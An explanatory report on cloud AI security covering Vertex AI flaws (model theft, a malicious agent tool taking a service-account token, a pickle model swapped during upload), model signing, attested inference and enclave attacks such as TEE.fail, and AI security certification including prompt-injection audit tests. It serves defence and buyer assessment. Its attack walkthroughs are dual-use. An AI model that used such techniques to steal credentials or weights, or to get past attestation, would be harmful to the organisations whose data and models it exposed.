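A poisoned model does its damage through its answers. A malicious model file can also attack the machine that loads it, because some file formats run code. The damage then depends on what that machine's service account can reach. Researchers at two security companies have tested this on Vertex AI, which Google renamed the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026. They published four reports:

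- **November 2024:** Unit 42's *ModeLeak* described how a malicious model could steal a company's other models.
- **January 2026:** Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, described how users with few permissions could take over more powerful accounts.
- **March 2026:** Unit 42's *Double Agents* described an agent whose default account could read all of a project's stored files.
- **June 2026:** Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, described how an outsider could swap a customer's model for a malicious one during upload.

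Hadad works for Unit 42, which belongs to Palo Alto Networks, and Shparaga and Hasson published their findings through XM Cyber. Both companies sell protection against such attacks. None of the four reports describes a real victim.

### How malicious code gets a credential

When a customer deploys a model or an agent, Google runs it in a *tenant project*, an area of the cloud that Google owns and manages on the customer's behalf. The program needs a credential to read its own files. It requests one from a *metadata service* on the same machine, which returns a temporary token for the machine's service account. By default, Google usually creates this account and chooses its permissions.

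Malicious code can request the token in the same way and then do anything the account can do, without breaking any further protection. The account's permissions therefore largely determine how much damage the attack can do.

### The 2024 model thefts

*ModeLeak*, which Palo Alto Networks released on 12 November 2024, covers two flaws. One affected training jobs, in which a customer's staff run their own code to tune a model. Anyone with permission to create such a job could run code as Google's Custom Code Service Agent. Least privilege failed because that account could read, write and delete storage across the project and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. An analyst who had no right to see the payroll could therefore have read it by submitting a training job.

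The other flaw allowed what SAIF calls model exfiltration. Unit 42 acted as both attacker and victim in a test project, and several controls failed.

| Step | Control that failed |
|---|---|
| An employee imports a malicious model from a public site | Checks on the model's origin and contents |
| Vertex AI starts the software packaged with the model, which connects to the attacker | Limits on outbound traffic |
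| The attacker lists the project's other deployments | Isolation between deployments |
| The attacker copies the other models | Least privilege for the service account |

The attacker's account could not create, change or delete anything, but read access was enough to steal models. Unit 42 copied every model deployed in the project, including *adapters*, the extra weights that tuning adds to a language model. The account could read the storage that held the adapter files, even though Google's console had greyed out the export button for tuned language models. A customer who saw the greyed-out button might have assumed that nobody could take those models.

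An adapter is of limited use without the model it modifies, and Unit 42 did not report obtaining the weights of Google's own models. But an adapter can contain traces of the company's data, and a competitor might use it to learn how the company tuned its model.

Unit 42 writes that Google fixed both flaws, but does not describe the changes. Both service accounts appear again in the 2026 reports. Shparaga and Hasson studied Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads work across a group of machines. A user with the read-only "Viewer" role could open a command line with full control of the main machine and take the Custom Code Service Agent's token. The token still gave read and write access to storage and BigQuery data, though its limited scope blocked attempts to manage other accounts.

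Hadad obtained a token for the other account, which Unit 42 had used to steal models in 2024. The token could still read models from other deployments in the same tenant project, including one complete model with its trained weights. Google may have closed the routes that Unit 42 reported without narrowing the accounts' permissions enough, or a later change may have restored the access. Either way, a customer who read in 2024 that Google had fixed the problem could not safely assume that deployments were isolated from one another.

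### The over-permissioned agents

The OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) dates the *Double Agents* disclosure to 31 March 2026. Unit 42 built an agent with a malicious tool and deployed it on Google's Agent Engine. Each time someone called the agent, the tool fetched the default service account's token. The token let the researchers read every storage bucket in the customer's project, regardless of the agent's intended task.

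Unit 42 also used the token to download private Google software images that form the core of the service, and found internal files that named other restricted storage. An attacker could study this material for further flaws.

Some controls worked. The researchers could not open the restricted storage they had found. The token's scope covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the account had no permission to use them by default. Google confirmed that the account could not alter the images that other customers' agents run on, so an attacker could not have infected those agents this way.

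An attacker would first have to get malicious code into an agent, for example by publishing a useful-looking agent for others to deploy. Someone inside the company might need only permission to update an existing agent, as Shparaga and Hasson had found two months earlier. They added malicious code to a currency conversion tool and gained access to the same default account, which could also read users' chat sessions and the agent's memories.

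### Bugs and documented defaults

Google treated some of these findings as bugs to fix and others as settings for customers to manage.

| Finding | Google's response | What customers still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| *ModeLeak* flaws | Fixed them | Vet models and limit who can deploy them |
| Viewer access to Ray machines | Said the service was "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team | Remove the relevant permissions from people who do not need them |
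| Agents' default account | Explained it more fully in the documentation and changed how its development kit deploys agents | Choose an account with fewer permissions |
| Model swapped during upload | Fixed the software kit | Install the new version |

SAIF tells organisations to treat least privilege as "the upper bound on agentic system permissions". An account that can read every file in a project does not meet that standard when its agent may need only one folder. SAIF also calls for tools that are secure by default, but customers got narrow permissions only if they knew to ask for them.

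CoSAI's division of responsibility fits this case better than SAIF's, which makes model consumers responsible for agents' permissions. Google chose the starting permissions, and a customer who has never heard of the default account is unlikely to replace it.

A broad default makes an agent less likely to fail for lack of a permission when a developer first tries it. However, Google's own alternative suggests that the default does not need to be so broad. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommends *agent identity*, which gives each agent its own account. A new agent can then write logs, call models and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes, but someone has to grant it access before it can read a storage bucket.

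Agent identity was still in preview in April 2026, just after Unit 42's disclosure. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announces its general release. As of August, the setup guide recommended agent identity, but agents still ran under the shared Google-managed account unless the developer chose otherwise. Google publishes that account's current permissions, so customers can check whether they still include storage access.

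Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* also describes how Google ties each token to the environment where the agent runs, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it elsewhere. Developers can turn this protection off, though Google strongly discourages it. The protection would not stop a malicious tool from using the token inside the agent's own environment and returning the data in a reply, so the narrow permissions probably matter more.

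Customers can also supply their own service account, as Google suggested to Unit 42. For models, this is the only way to change what a prediction server can reach, because customers cannot edit the permissions of Google's default account for that job. Google Cloud limits each project to 20 custom accounts per region for each service, so 50 models deployed in one project and region would have to share accounts. When a model processes data in batches, Google's service account still reads and writes the data, even if the customer has supplied another.

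An auditor can find which account a particular agent uses in Google's console, but not in Curry and Beanish's list of features. A tester can then put a harmless file in a storage bucket unrelated to the agent's task and deploy a test agent under the same account to try to read the file, which Google Cloud should block.

### When loading a model runs code

Many models in Python, the main programming language for AI, are saved in a format called *pickle*. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. They run as the file loads, before the program can check whether the result is a model.

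Hadad used this in an attack on Google's Python software development kit for Vertex AI. The attacker needed only the identifier of the victim's project, which is often public, and not access to the project itself.

1. The kit stored uploaded models in a bucket with a predictable name, made from the project's identifier and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so the attacker created a bucket with that name first.
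2. When the victim uploaded a model, the kit checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it. The model went to the attacker's bucket.
3. A program belonging to the attacker noticed the file and replaced it with a malicious pickle.
4. Google's service account collected the replacement. When the victim deployed the model, the file ran the attacker's code and sent out the server's token.

The attacker had about two and a half seconds after the upload to swap the file before Google collected it. In Hadad's test, the malicious file was in place after 1.4 seconds. The attack worked only if the victim had not named a bucket and the default one did not already exist, so it mainly threatened projects new to Vertex AI or to a particular region.

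The flaw in the second step was a missing ownership check, an ordinary software bug. Hadad reported it on 5 March 2026. Google added a random value to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. The complete fix took 41 days, while Amazon took seven and a half months over its sandbox. Hadad confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the kit and advises developers to install 1.148.0 or later. Neither fix changes what the prediction server's account can access.

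### Safer formats and scanning

Grzelak and colleagues point to Safetensors, a file format that holds only a model's weights and a description of them, so loading a file doesn't run any code from it. A company can require this format for any model it downloads.

Safetensors alone would not have stopped either model attack on Vertex AI. In *ModeLeak*, the malicious code was in the software image packaged with the model, not in the weights. Hadad's test used scikit-learn, a toolkit for simpler statistical models. Scikit-learn users usually save models as whole Python objects, and a company that needs such objects has to use another format or trust whoever made the file. Safetensors also cannot reveal a backdoor that a model learned in training, because the backdoor is in the weights.

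Agents can have the same problem as models. Unit 42 found that Agent Engine had stored its test agent's code as a pickle file, and warned that anyone who could alter that file might be able to run code in the agent's environment, though it did not test this. Google also lets developers deploy agents from source files, without a staging bucket.

Scanners can inspect a pickle file without loading it and flag instructions that open network connections or start other programs. Scanning catches careless attacks, but an attacker can disguise the instructions and test the file against the same scanner beforehand. Curry and Beanish recommend a Google service that scans software images for known vulnerabilities, but it could easily miss a purpose-built backdoor like Unit 42's, which doesn't need one.

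The scan also has to examine the copy of the model that the server is about to load. In Hadad's attack, a scan on the developer's computer would have found a clean model, because the attacker replaced it afterwards.

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature lets a recipient detect this kind of swap. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a format called OpenSSF Model Signing. It works as follows:

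1. **Hashing.** The signer's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights and settings. It lists the file names and hashes in a *manifest*. Changing a single weight changes the hash.
2. **Signing.** The signer, who may be the developer or a company's automated build system, signs the manifest with a private key. A service called Sigstore, which Google helped develop, can instead issue a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's login and record the signature in a public log. The signer then has no long-term key for a thief to steal.
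3. **Verifying.** The recipient computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. The recipient also checks that the signature is valid and that it belongs to the expected signer.

Hadad's replacement would have failed if the server had loaded only models signed by the company's build system, because its hash would not have matched the manifest. If the server had accepted a valid signature from anyone, the attacker could have signed the malicious file and uploaded the new signature with it.

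A signature proves who signed a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. The publisher of the malicious model in *ModeLeak* could have signed it properly, and it would have passed every signature check. Signing helps most when a company already has good reason to trust the signer.

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing tools in April 2025, and CoSAI published a guide to signing that September. The chip maker NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Under SAIF, models should be "verifiably integrity-protected during development and deployment", and signing is a direct way to do this. But in Curry and Beanish's guide to Google Cloud, the feature that blocks unsigned software covers container images, and for signing models they refer readers to CoSAI. A signature gives no protection unless a server checks it before loading the model,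 so Google Cloud customers may have to build that check themselves.

### Protecting weights from theft

The Vertex AI thefts involved customers' own models. The weights of a leading model such as Gemini are much more valuable, and attackers may include intelligence agencies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, defines five security levels by which attackers a system could probably stop.

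| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations |

The scale is useful because the same control can be adequate against one attacker and nearly useless against another. RAND concluded that stopping the most capable states would require much more investment over the coming years.

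Access control matters at every level. One of RAND's main recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. In 2024, Vertex AI instead made a separate copy of customers' models for each deployment and gave one account access to all the copies. A system in which a single malicious download exposes every deployed model would have trouble reaching level 3.

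**Encryption** lets customers who manage their own keys cut off a thief with a stolen service account by revoking the keys once they discover the theft. This doesn't protect copies already taken. Weights also have to be readable while the model runs. Google offers hardware that encrypts them in memory and keeps them from the cloud's own administrators, but customers have to choose it.

Limits on outbound traffic can stop or slow a thief who has got past the other controls. If a server could send out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 116 days, which gives the owner time to notice, but copying a 100-megabyte adapter would take about 17 minutes. A speed limit therefore protects large models much better than a customer's adapters. For adapters, it is safer to block all outbound traffic except to approved destinations.

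Unit 42 found copies of customers' models in tenant projects, so customers who set up Google's service perimeter should ask whether it also covers those copies.

Providers disclose little that would help a buyer rate their security on RAND's scale. Google Cloud describes "extensive access controls" and advanced detection around its foundation models, but gives no security level. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities, but these targets don't show what protection Gemini has now. Microsoft's coverage figures show how widely it has applied certain controls, but not which attackers those controls would stop. AWS tells customers how to encrypt and restrict access to tuned models, but this guidance reveals little about how AWS protects its own models.

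Providers have good reason to keep the details of their defences private, since these would help an attacker. But they could still say which level they believe they have reached, who tested it and when.

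## Private AI Compute and inference that outsiders can check

A company that sends prompts to a rented model usually has to trust the provider to handle them as promised. Apple's 2024 article *Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers generally can't check a cloud AI service's promise not to log certain data, and that a later update could start logging it by accident without anyone outside noticing.

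*Confidential computing* provides proof for part of that promise. The processor keeps a program and its data in an *enclave*, an isolated and encrypted environment that even the machine's administrators should be unable to read. It can also attest to which software is running there. Private AI Compute, which Google launched in November 2025, uses this approach to run Gemini models on personal data from people's phones.

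### How attestation works

Suppose a phone needs a large cloud model to summarise a private conversation. In its fullest form, attestation works as follows:

1. **Publish.** The provider adds a hash of each approved version of its server software to a public log. Outsiders can tell if it later alters or deletes an entry.
2. **Measure.** As a server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the *measurement*.
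3. **Sign.** The processor signs the measurement with a key that only a genuine chip should have. The signed report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created.
4. **Compare.** The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the public log.
5. **Send.** If everything matches, the phone encrypts the conversation so that only that enclave can decrypt it. Otherwise, the phone sends nothing.

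If the provider secretly added code that saved every conversation, the measurement would change and the phone would refuse to connect. The provider could add the altered version to the log, but researchers could then find it.

Attestation uses a hash to prove which code is running, but it doesn't prove that the code is sound, and a program with a serious bug can still pass. The hash identifies the compiled program, so to connect it to published source code, someone has to compile that code and get the same hash. The proof also depends on the hardware, because anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge its reports.

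Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, set the precedent in 2024. Apple's devices check each server against a public log before sending data, and researchers can run the real server software in a virtual machine that Apple provides. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that one researcher found this way. The software that sets up each server let an attacker write files with full administrative rights and redirect the server's monitoring data. Apple paid a $150,000 reward. Attestation could not have revealed the flaw because Apple had approved the software that contained it.

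### What Google built

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the technical brief for the launch, describes several layers of protection:

- **Protected hardware:** The servers that receive and route requests run in enclaves on AMD processors. The models run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, on a platform that Google says gives comparable protection.
- **Encrypted connections:** The phone's request stays encrypted between protected servers, and the servers check one another before connecting.
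- **No staff access:** Administrators cannot open a command line on these servers, even in an emergency. The system discards a user's data at the end of the session and by default blocks data from leaving.
- **Hidden identities:** Relays that other companies run hide the phone's internet address, and anonymous tokens replace the user's identity. An insider would therefore struggle to single out one person's requests.

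At launch, however, the phone accepted any server that could use the private key matching the phone's public key, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security consultancy NCC Group. The phone did not compare a measurement with a public list. A Google system called Keystore held the private key and used it to decrypt requests only for a server with a signed token. Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to Google's machines, gave this token to the server that receives requests after checking the server's attestation.

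The phone therefore relied on Google's internal systems to check the software. If Google made Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server that copied users' data elsewhere, the phone could not detect it. Google published hashes of its server programs, but the phone did not use them to decide whether to connect.

This design requires some trust in Google, because Google makes the chips that process the data. Methods for computing on encrypted data would avoid the need for that trust, but Anderson and colleagues estimate that AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks those methods can handle.

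### What outsiders can inspect

Google has since moved closer to Apple's model. On 23 September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a planned memory for the service. According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), Google also published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of another independent audit. Devices will be able to check the software before sending personal data, so a customer should confirm that a particular device already does this.

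| Service | What the user's device checks | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI Compute at launch | That the server can use a key Google controls | Hashes of server programs; more for auditors Google admits |
| Private AI Compute after the September 2026 changes | The server software, once the feature reaches the device | A public record of the software, and audit results |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The server's measurement against a public log | The server software, which researchers can run themselves |
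| A customer's service on rented confidential hardware | Whatever the customer builds in | Whatever the customer publishes |

The planned memory could also let an attacker who compromised an enclave see more than the current request. Until now, the service has erased everything when a task ended. Google says it will encrypt stored memories with keys that exist only on users' devices, but an enclave has to decrypt the memories temporarily to use them.

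Apple now runs part of its system on Google's machines, under stricter terms than Google's phone users had at launch. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple's devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system, and for components that could leak user data, it requires evidence from at least two independent hardware vendors. It promises to publish all the software and give researchers access to live servers. Google Cloud adds that the two companies developed open-source software for the host machines so that others can inspect it. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) notes that the full set of protections was not in place when Apple announced the arrangement on 8 June, and that Apple planned to phase it in over the summer.

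Microsoft and Amazon sell confidential computing as a component, so the customer who builds on it decides how much outsiders can check. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes how a small company's journal app, built on Microsoft Azure, checks signed evidence from the AMD processor, the virtual machine and the NVIDIA graphics chip before sending anything to a model. The app is open source and contains the values it will accept, so the company cannot change them without releasing a new version to everyone. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves also produce signed measurements, which a customer can require before releasing a decryption key.

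Google sells similar tools. NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment* covers Confidential Space, which can have Intel's verification service check the attestation. This helps customers who do not want Google to vouch for its own machines. But companies that send prompts to an ordinary hosted model get none of these protections unless the provider sets them up on its own servers.

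### The NCC Group review

Google hired NCC Group to review Private AI Compute before its launch. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, including 15 on the public report. They examined the architecture, the encryption, the code of the server that receives requests, the relays and the rules on outgoing data. They did not examine AMD's enclaves or the phone apps, so they assumed that the AMD hardware works.

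Anderson and colleagues list 11 findings: three medium, four low and four informational. These are some of them:

| Finding | Rating | Response or limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could exhaust a program's memory in two ways (two findings) | Medium | Google was working on fixes |
| Timing could link a user to a request | Medium | Google called the risk theoretical, because many people use the service at once |
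| The encrypted connection did not verify a full record of its own setup | Low | Google was designing a fix |
| Google and a relay company could together identify a user | Informational | The relay company's contract forbids it |
| A crash tool showed developers a program's error output | Informational | Google said it removes user data from that output |

The memory flaws could make the service unavailable but would not expose anyone's data. The report's summary rates this kind of risk low, but its table of findings rates both flaws medium, so a buyer should read the table too.

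The timing problem matters more for privacy. A phone authenticates itself to one server, and its request then reaches another. If only one person were using the service at that moment, someone who could see both servers' records could match the person to the request. NCC Group considers timing attacks the most prominent privacy risk, because a lone insider might be able to carry one out and Google would be unlikely to notice.

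The report lists all 11 findings as "Reported", so it does not establish that Google fixed any of them. It includes Google's statement that it had repaired a tool for checking software approvals, which an attacker could have used to make a false approval look genuine, but it records no retest.

NCC Group also had to take some of Google's claims on trust. Its consultants lacked permission to inspect crash records directly, so Google's staff crashed the programs while the consultants watched by screen share. The consultants could not confirm that user data never entered other programs, and they only lightly reviewed more than 370 connections to other services. At the time, only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could verify the software.

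NCC Group's review is good evidence that the design would protect users from a rogue employee. It is much weaker evidence for the brief's promise that user data is unavailable to anyone else, "including Google", because NCC Group concluded that the protection holds "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise.

### Attacks on protected hardware

In October 2025, academic researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in *TEE.fail* how they built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

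The equipment includes an *interposer*, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. That traffic is encrypted, but the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers used this to steal an Intel attestation key:

1. Before signing a report, Intel's software fills a table in memory with values it will need. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry.
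2. The software then works through the secret key a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it uses the matching entry in the table.
3. The attacker recognises the encrypted entry and learns those bits. A single signing operation is enough to recover the key.

With the stolen key, an attacker can sign a report for any software on an unprotected machine. A user's device would accept the signature as valid and send its data. The researchers also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI workloads outside any enclave. They extracted signing keys from a program inside an enclave on AMD's processors. They did not test Google's service, but it uses the same AMD enclave technology.

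TEE.fail followed two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. According to Intel, WireTap read encrypted memory on older servers, while Battering RAM used an interposer to redirect memory addresses and gain access to protected data.

The chip makers do not consider such attacks their responsibility. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. AMD did fix a different flaw that December, even though it also required physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). The memory weakness is harder to fix. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic.

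The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Whether the chip makers' position is reasonable depends on whom the customer fears. A burglar or a lone technician would have trouble getting both kinds of access in a guarded data centre, and Google counts physical security among its protections. But the provider already has both, so a customer who distrusts the provider cannot rely on the hardware alone.

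Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a server is in a secure location, or accepting only processors known to be in one. Apple's ledger of Google machines serves a similar purpose. It should help devices reject a forged report from an unknown machine, but it might not reveal an interposer on a listed machine.

Some newer attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, a 2026 attack, lets a malicious cloud host read and change memory in AMD enclaves and forge attestations, with a 100% success rate. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on an older AMD server chip that extracts the secret the chip uses to derive its attestation keys. The journal app sensibly refuses processors whose certificates show outdated firmware, but an attacker with that secret could presumably forge the evidence this check relies on.

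Using attestation to protect model weights has the same problem. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system that releases a decryption key only to attested machines. Checking that a signature is valid cannot show whether someone has already stolen the signing key.

### Which threats this approach answers

Confidential computing protects mainly against people who run the servers or break into them, and much less against threats that arrive as ordinary data or use permissions the customer has granted.

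| Threat | Protection from attested inference |
|---|---|
| An administrator who wants to read prompts | Strong, if the enclave holds |
| An intruder on the provider's other servers | Strong, because those servers see only encrypted data |
| A provider that secretly changes the software | Strong only if users' devices check the measurement and outsiders inspect the code |
| Someone with both physical access and control of the operating system | Weak on current Intel and AMD servers |
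| Prompt injection | None |
| A backdoor from poisoned training data | None |
| An agent with too many permissions | None |

EchoLeak would still have worked if Copilot had run in a perfect enclave, because the attack used only software that Microsoft had approved. An enclave also would not have stopped a malicious tool in a Vertex AI agent from using the default account to read every file in a project.

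If the measurement includes the model file, attestation can detect when someone swaps in a poisoned model, as Hadad did during an upload. Like a signature, it cannot reveal a backdoor learned in training.

Data can also leak before it reaches the enclave or after it leaves. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) discusses a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. Although enclave-only providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, one case is too few to conclude that they leak more often than others, and it does not show that anyone broke into an enclave. Customers can run the same test on any provider, with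 or without attestation, by putting a unique fake password in a prompt and setting an alert for its use.

Private AI Compute also discards prompts, so investigators would have no record of what an attacker wrote, as with unlogged prompts on Google's AI platform. A company that uses such a service for an agent should keep its own record, outside the enclave, of the agent's actions and decide who may read it.

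## Outside certification of AI security

Google hired NCC Group to study one service in depth. Few customers could commission a review like that, so most rely on certificates, which show that an outside auditor has checked a provider against a published standard. A certificate may cover only some of the provider's products, and the auditor may have read documents without testing whether the security measures work.

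The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, runs a certification programme for AI. It publishes a list of controls, a questionnaire based on that list, and a registry of companies that have answered the questionnaire or passed an audit. Google and Amazon are corporate members, so they presumably help fund the body that lists them.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance first published its *AI Controls Matrix* in July 2025, with 243 controls in 18 domains. It extends the alliance's older matrix for cloud services, so many of its controls, such as those on backups and source code, would suit any software company. The current version has 247 controls and a matching questionnaire of 320 questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Thirteen of the controls are in the Model Security domain, which covers threats such as poisoning and weight theft.

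The alliance divides responsibility among five roles: model providers, application providers, companies that supply services for combining models and tools, cloud providers, and customers. That is more than SAIF's two roles but fewer than CoSAI's eight.

Bregkou, who works for the alliance, also reports how many of the 247 controls other frameworks already cover.

| Framework | Covers fully | Covers partly | Does not cover |
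|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, the German government's criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| AI risk guidance from NIST, the US standards institute | 18 | 119 | 110 |

The alliance made this comparison itself and has an interest in showing that its matrix adds something. The figure for ISO/IEC 42001 may also make the standard look stronger than it is. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) argues that the standard calls for AI risk assessments but lacks a mature set of controls matched to specific threats. Both assessments could be right, because a standard can cover a subject and still leave each company to decide how to handle it.

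Of the 104 controls missing from AIUC-1, 97 cover areas such as physical security that it deliberately leaves to other standards. The other seven missing controls are specific to AI, and one directly addresses prompt injection.

### One control, from wording to evidence

That control is AIS-15, "Prompt Differentiation". It requires mechanisms that let a model clearly distinguish a user's instructions from data and from the developer's instructions. It does not name a mechanism, so it is closer to a principle than a specific measure.

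The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) turn this aim into a series of checks. For a company that sells the assistant that answers a supplier's email, an audit would go roughly as follows:

1. **Interview the engineers.** The auditor asks how the application builds its prompts and collects the design documents.
2. **Check the inventory.** The company lists every feature that uses a model. The auditor compares the list with the code, the product documentation and even the marketing material to find anything missing.
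3. **Choose a sample.** The auditor ranks the features by risk and selects some for closer inspection. The email assistant should rank high because it connects to other systems.
4. **Inspect the prompts.** The auditor checks that the company stores the developer's instructions separately, combines them with other text on its own server, and marks where one ends and the other begins.
5. **Try to get past the boundary.** The auditor puts fake boundary markers in the input, hides instructions in data fields and changes the text's encoding, then checks whether the model still follows the developer's instructions.
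6. **Judge the result.** The auditor considers how well the separation works and whether the company keeps testing it.

The inventory check addresses one of the most common failures Mandiant found, and the attempts to get past the boundary produce evidence that documents cannot. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Auditing Guidelines* describe the audit steps as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. For this control, they set no minimum number of attempts and no maximum failure rate, so two auditors could follow them and reach opposite conclusions. For example, if attempts are independent, an assistant that obeys one planted instruction in 50 would resist every one of ten attempts about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), but every one of 300 attempts only about 0.2% of the time.

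The wording also calls for a separation that, David C argues, developers may never be able to guarantee. An auditor can confirm that the company marks outside text and that some attacks fail, but should be wary of concluding that the model reliably distinguishes that text from the rest of its input.

AIS-11, a control on agents' boundaries, is easier to audit. The auditor asks for a list of each agent's permitted actions, checks that software outside the model enforces the limits, and looks in the logs for violations and evidence that someone investigated them. For the email assistant, the auditor could watch the mail service block a message. A customer comparing two providers would probably learn more from their evidence for AIS-11 than for AIS-15.

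Auditors need to test even deterministic controls. Under the guidelines, auditors should review a sandbox's outbound traffic restrictions and any reports of escape attempts. An auditor who read only Amazon's documentation could have approved its Code Interpreter sandbox, and only a test that included domain name lookups would have revealed the gap BeyondTrust found.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) apply similar steps to companies that train models. Auditors confirm that a sample of models went through adversarial testing before release. They also check that the company signs its model files and validates them before deployment, which would help against a swap like Hadad's. For the control on independent assessments, auditors review earlier audit reports and check what they covered. A customer should therefore find out which findings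 come from new tests and which from another auditor's report.

### Self-assessment and level 2

The certification programme is called STAR for AI. At level 1, a provider fills in the questionnaire itself. This is self-assessment, like Google's SAIF questionnaire, but the alliance publishes the answers, so customers can read and challenge them.

A provider can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated service that uses a language model to grade them and awards a badge for a passing score. The score reflects how complete and clear the answers are and how mature the company's governance appears (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). In the version for ordinary cloud services, the Cloud Security Alliance sends the detailed grades only to the provider. Members can resubmit as often as they like, and other companies up to ten times. This gives providers useful feedback, but they can also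 raise their scores by writing better answers without improving their controls.

Level 2 adds a third-party check, though its scope has changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) lists three requirements for the November 2025 launch: an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire, and a Valid-AI-ted score. An outside auditor examined how the company managed AI, and software graded the company's answers about its security controls. The launch rules did not require anyone outside the company to test those controls.

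They also let a company answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it has documented the gaps and set a date for fixing them. This gives companies a reason to admit problems, but a customer who counts the "yes" answers without reading the explanations will miss the gaps.

Zendesk, a customer-service software company and one of the first two companies at level 2, says the level requires a comprehensive, independent audit of a company's AI security controls. The launch rules required less, although Zendesk may have commissioned further checks.

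The Cloud Security Alliance has since added other ways to qualify. Its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes extending an audit under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, to the controls in the AI matrix. Companies can also build on ISO/IEC 42001, on both ISO standards, or on a SOC 2 audit report, prepared by accountants. Every route still includes a questionnaire that has passed the automated grading.

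For the ISO routes, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (October 2026) requires the auditor to submit the certification to the registry. This makes it harder for a company to exaggerate what the auditor approved. A level 2 entry from 2025 may therefore rest on less evidence than one from late 2026, so customers should check an entry's date and route as well as its level.

Few companies were certified at first, so the lack of a certificate revealed little about a provider. Andesite, which sells AI for security teams, announced in late January 2026 that it was the third company in the world to reach level 2. (Its press release gives the year as 2025, but level 2 did not exist in January 2025.)

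### Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the registry

Microsoft 365 is the only service from the three providers with AI entries in the latest registry listings found for each company.

| Service | Date of listing | AI entries | Cloud security entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, including Copilot | 27 November 2026 | Questionnaire, ISO/IEC 42001 and level 2 | Self-assessment |
| Microsoft Azure | 27 November 2026 | None | Self-assessment and certification |
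| Amazon Web Services | 7 October 2026 | None | Self-assessment and certification |
| Google Cloud Platform | 27 August 2026 | None | Self-assessment, certification and SOC 2 |

The name of the service matters in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Microsoft*, because a company that builds its own agents on Azure cannot rely on the entry for Microsoft 365. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Microsoft Azure* records that Microsoft renewed its cloud entries in November 2026, so the gap is not due to an old listing.

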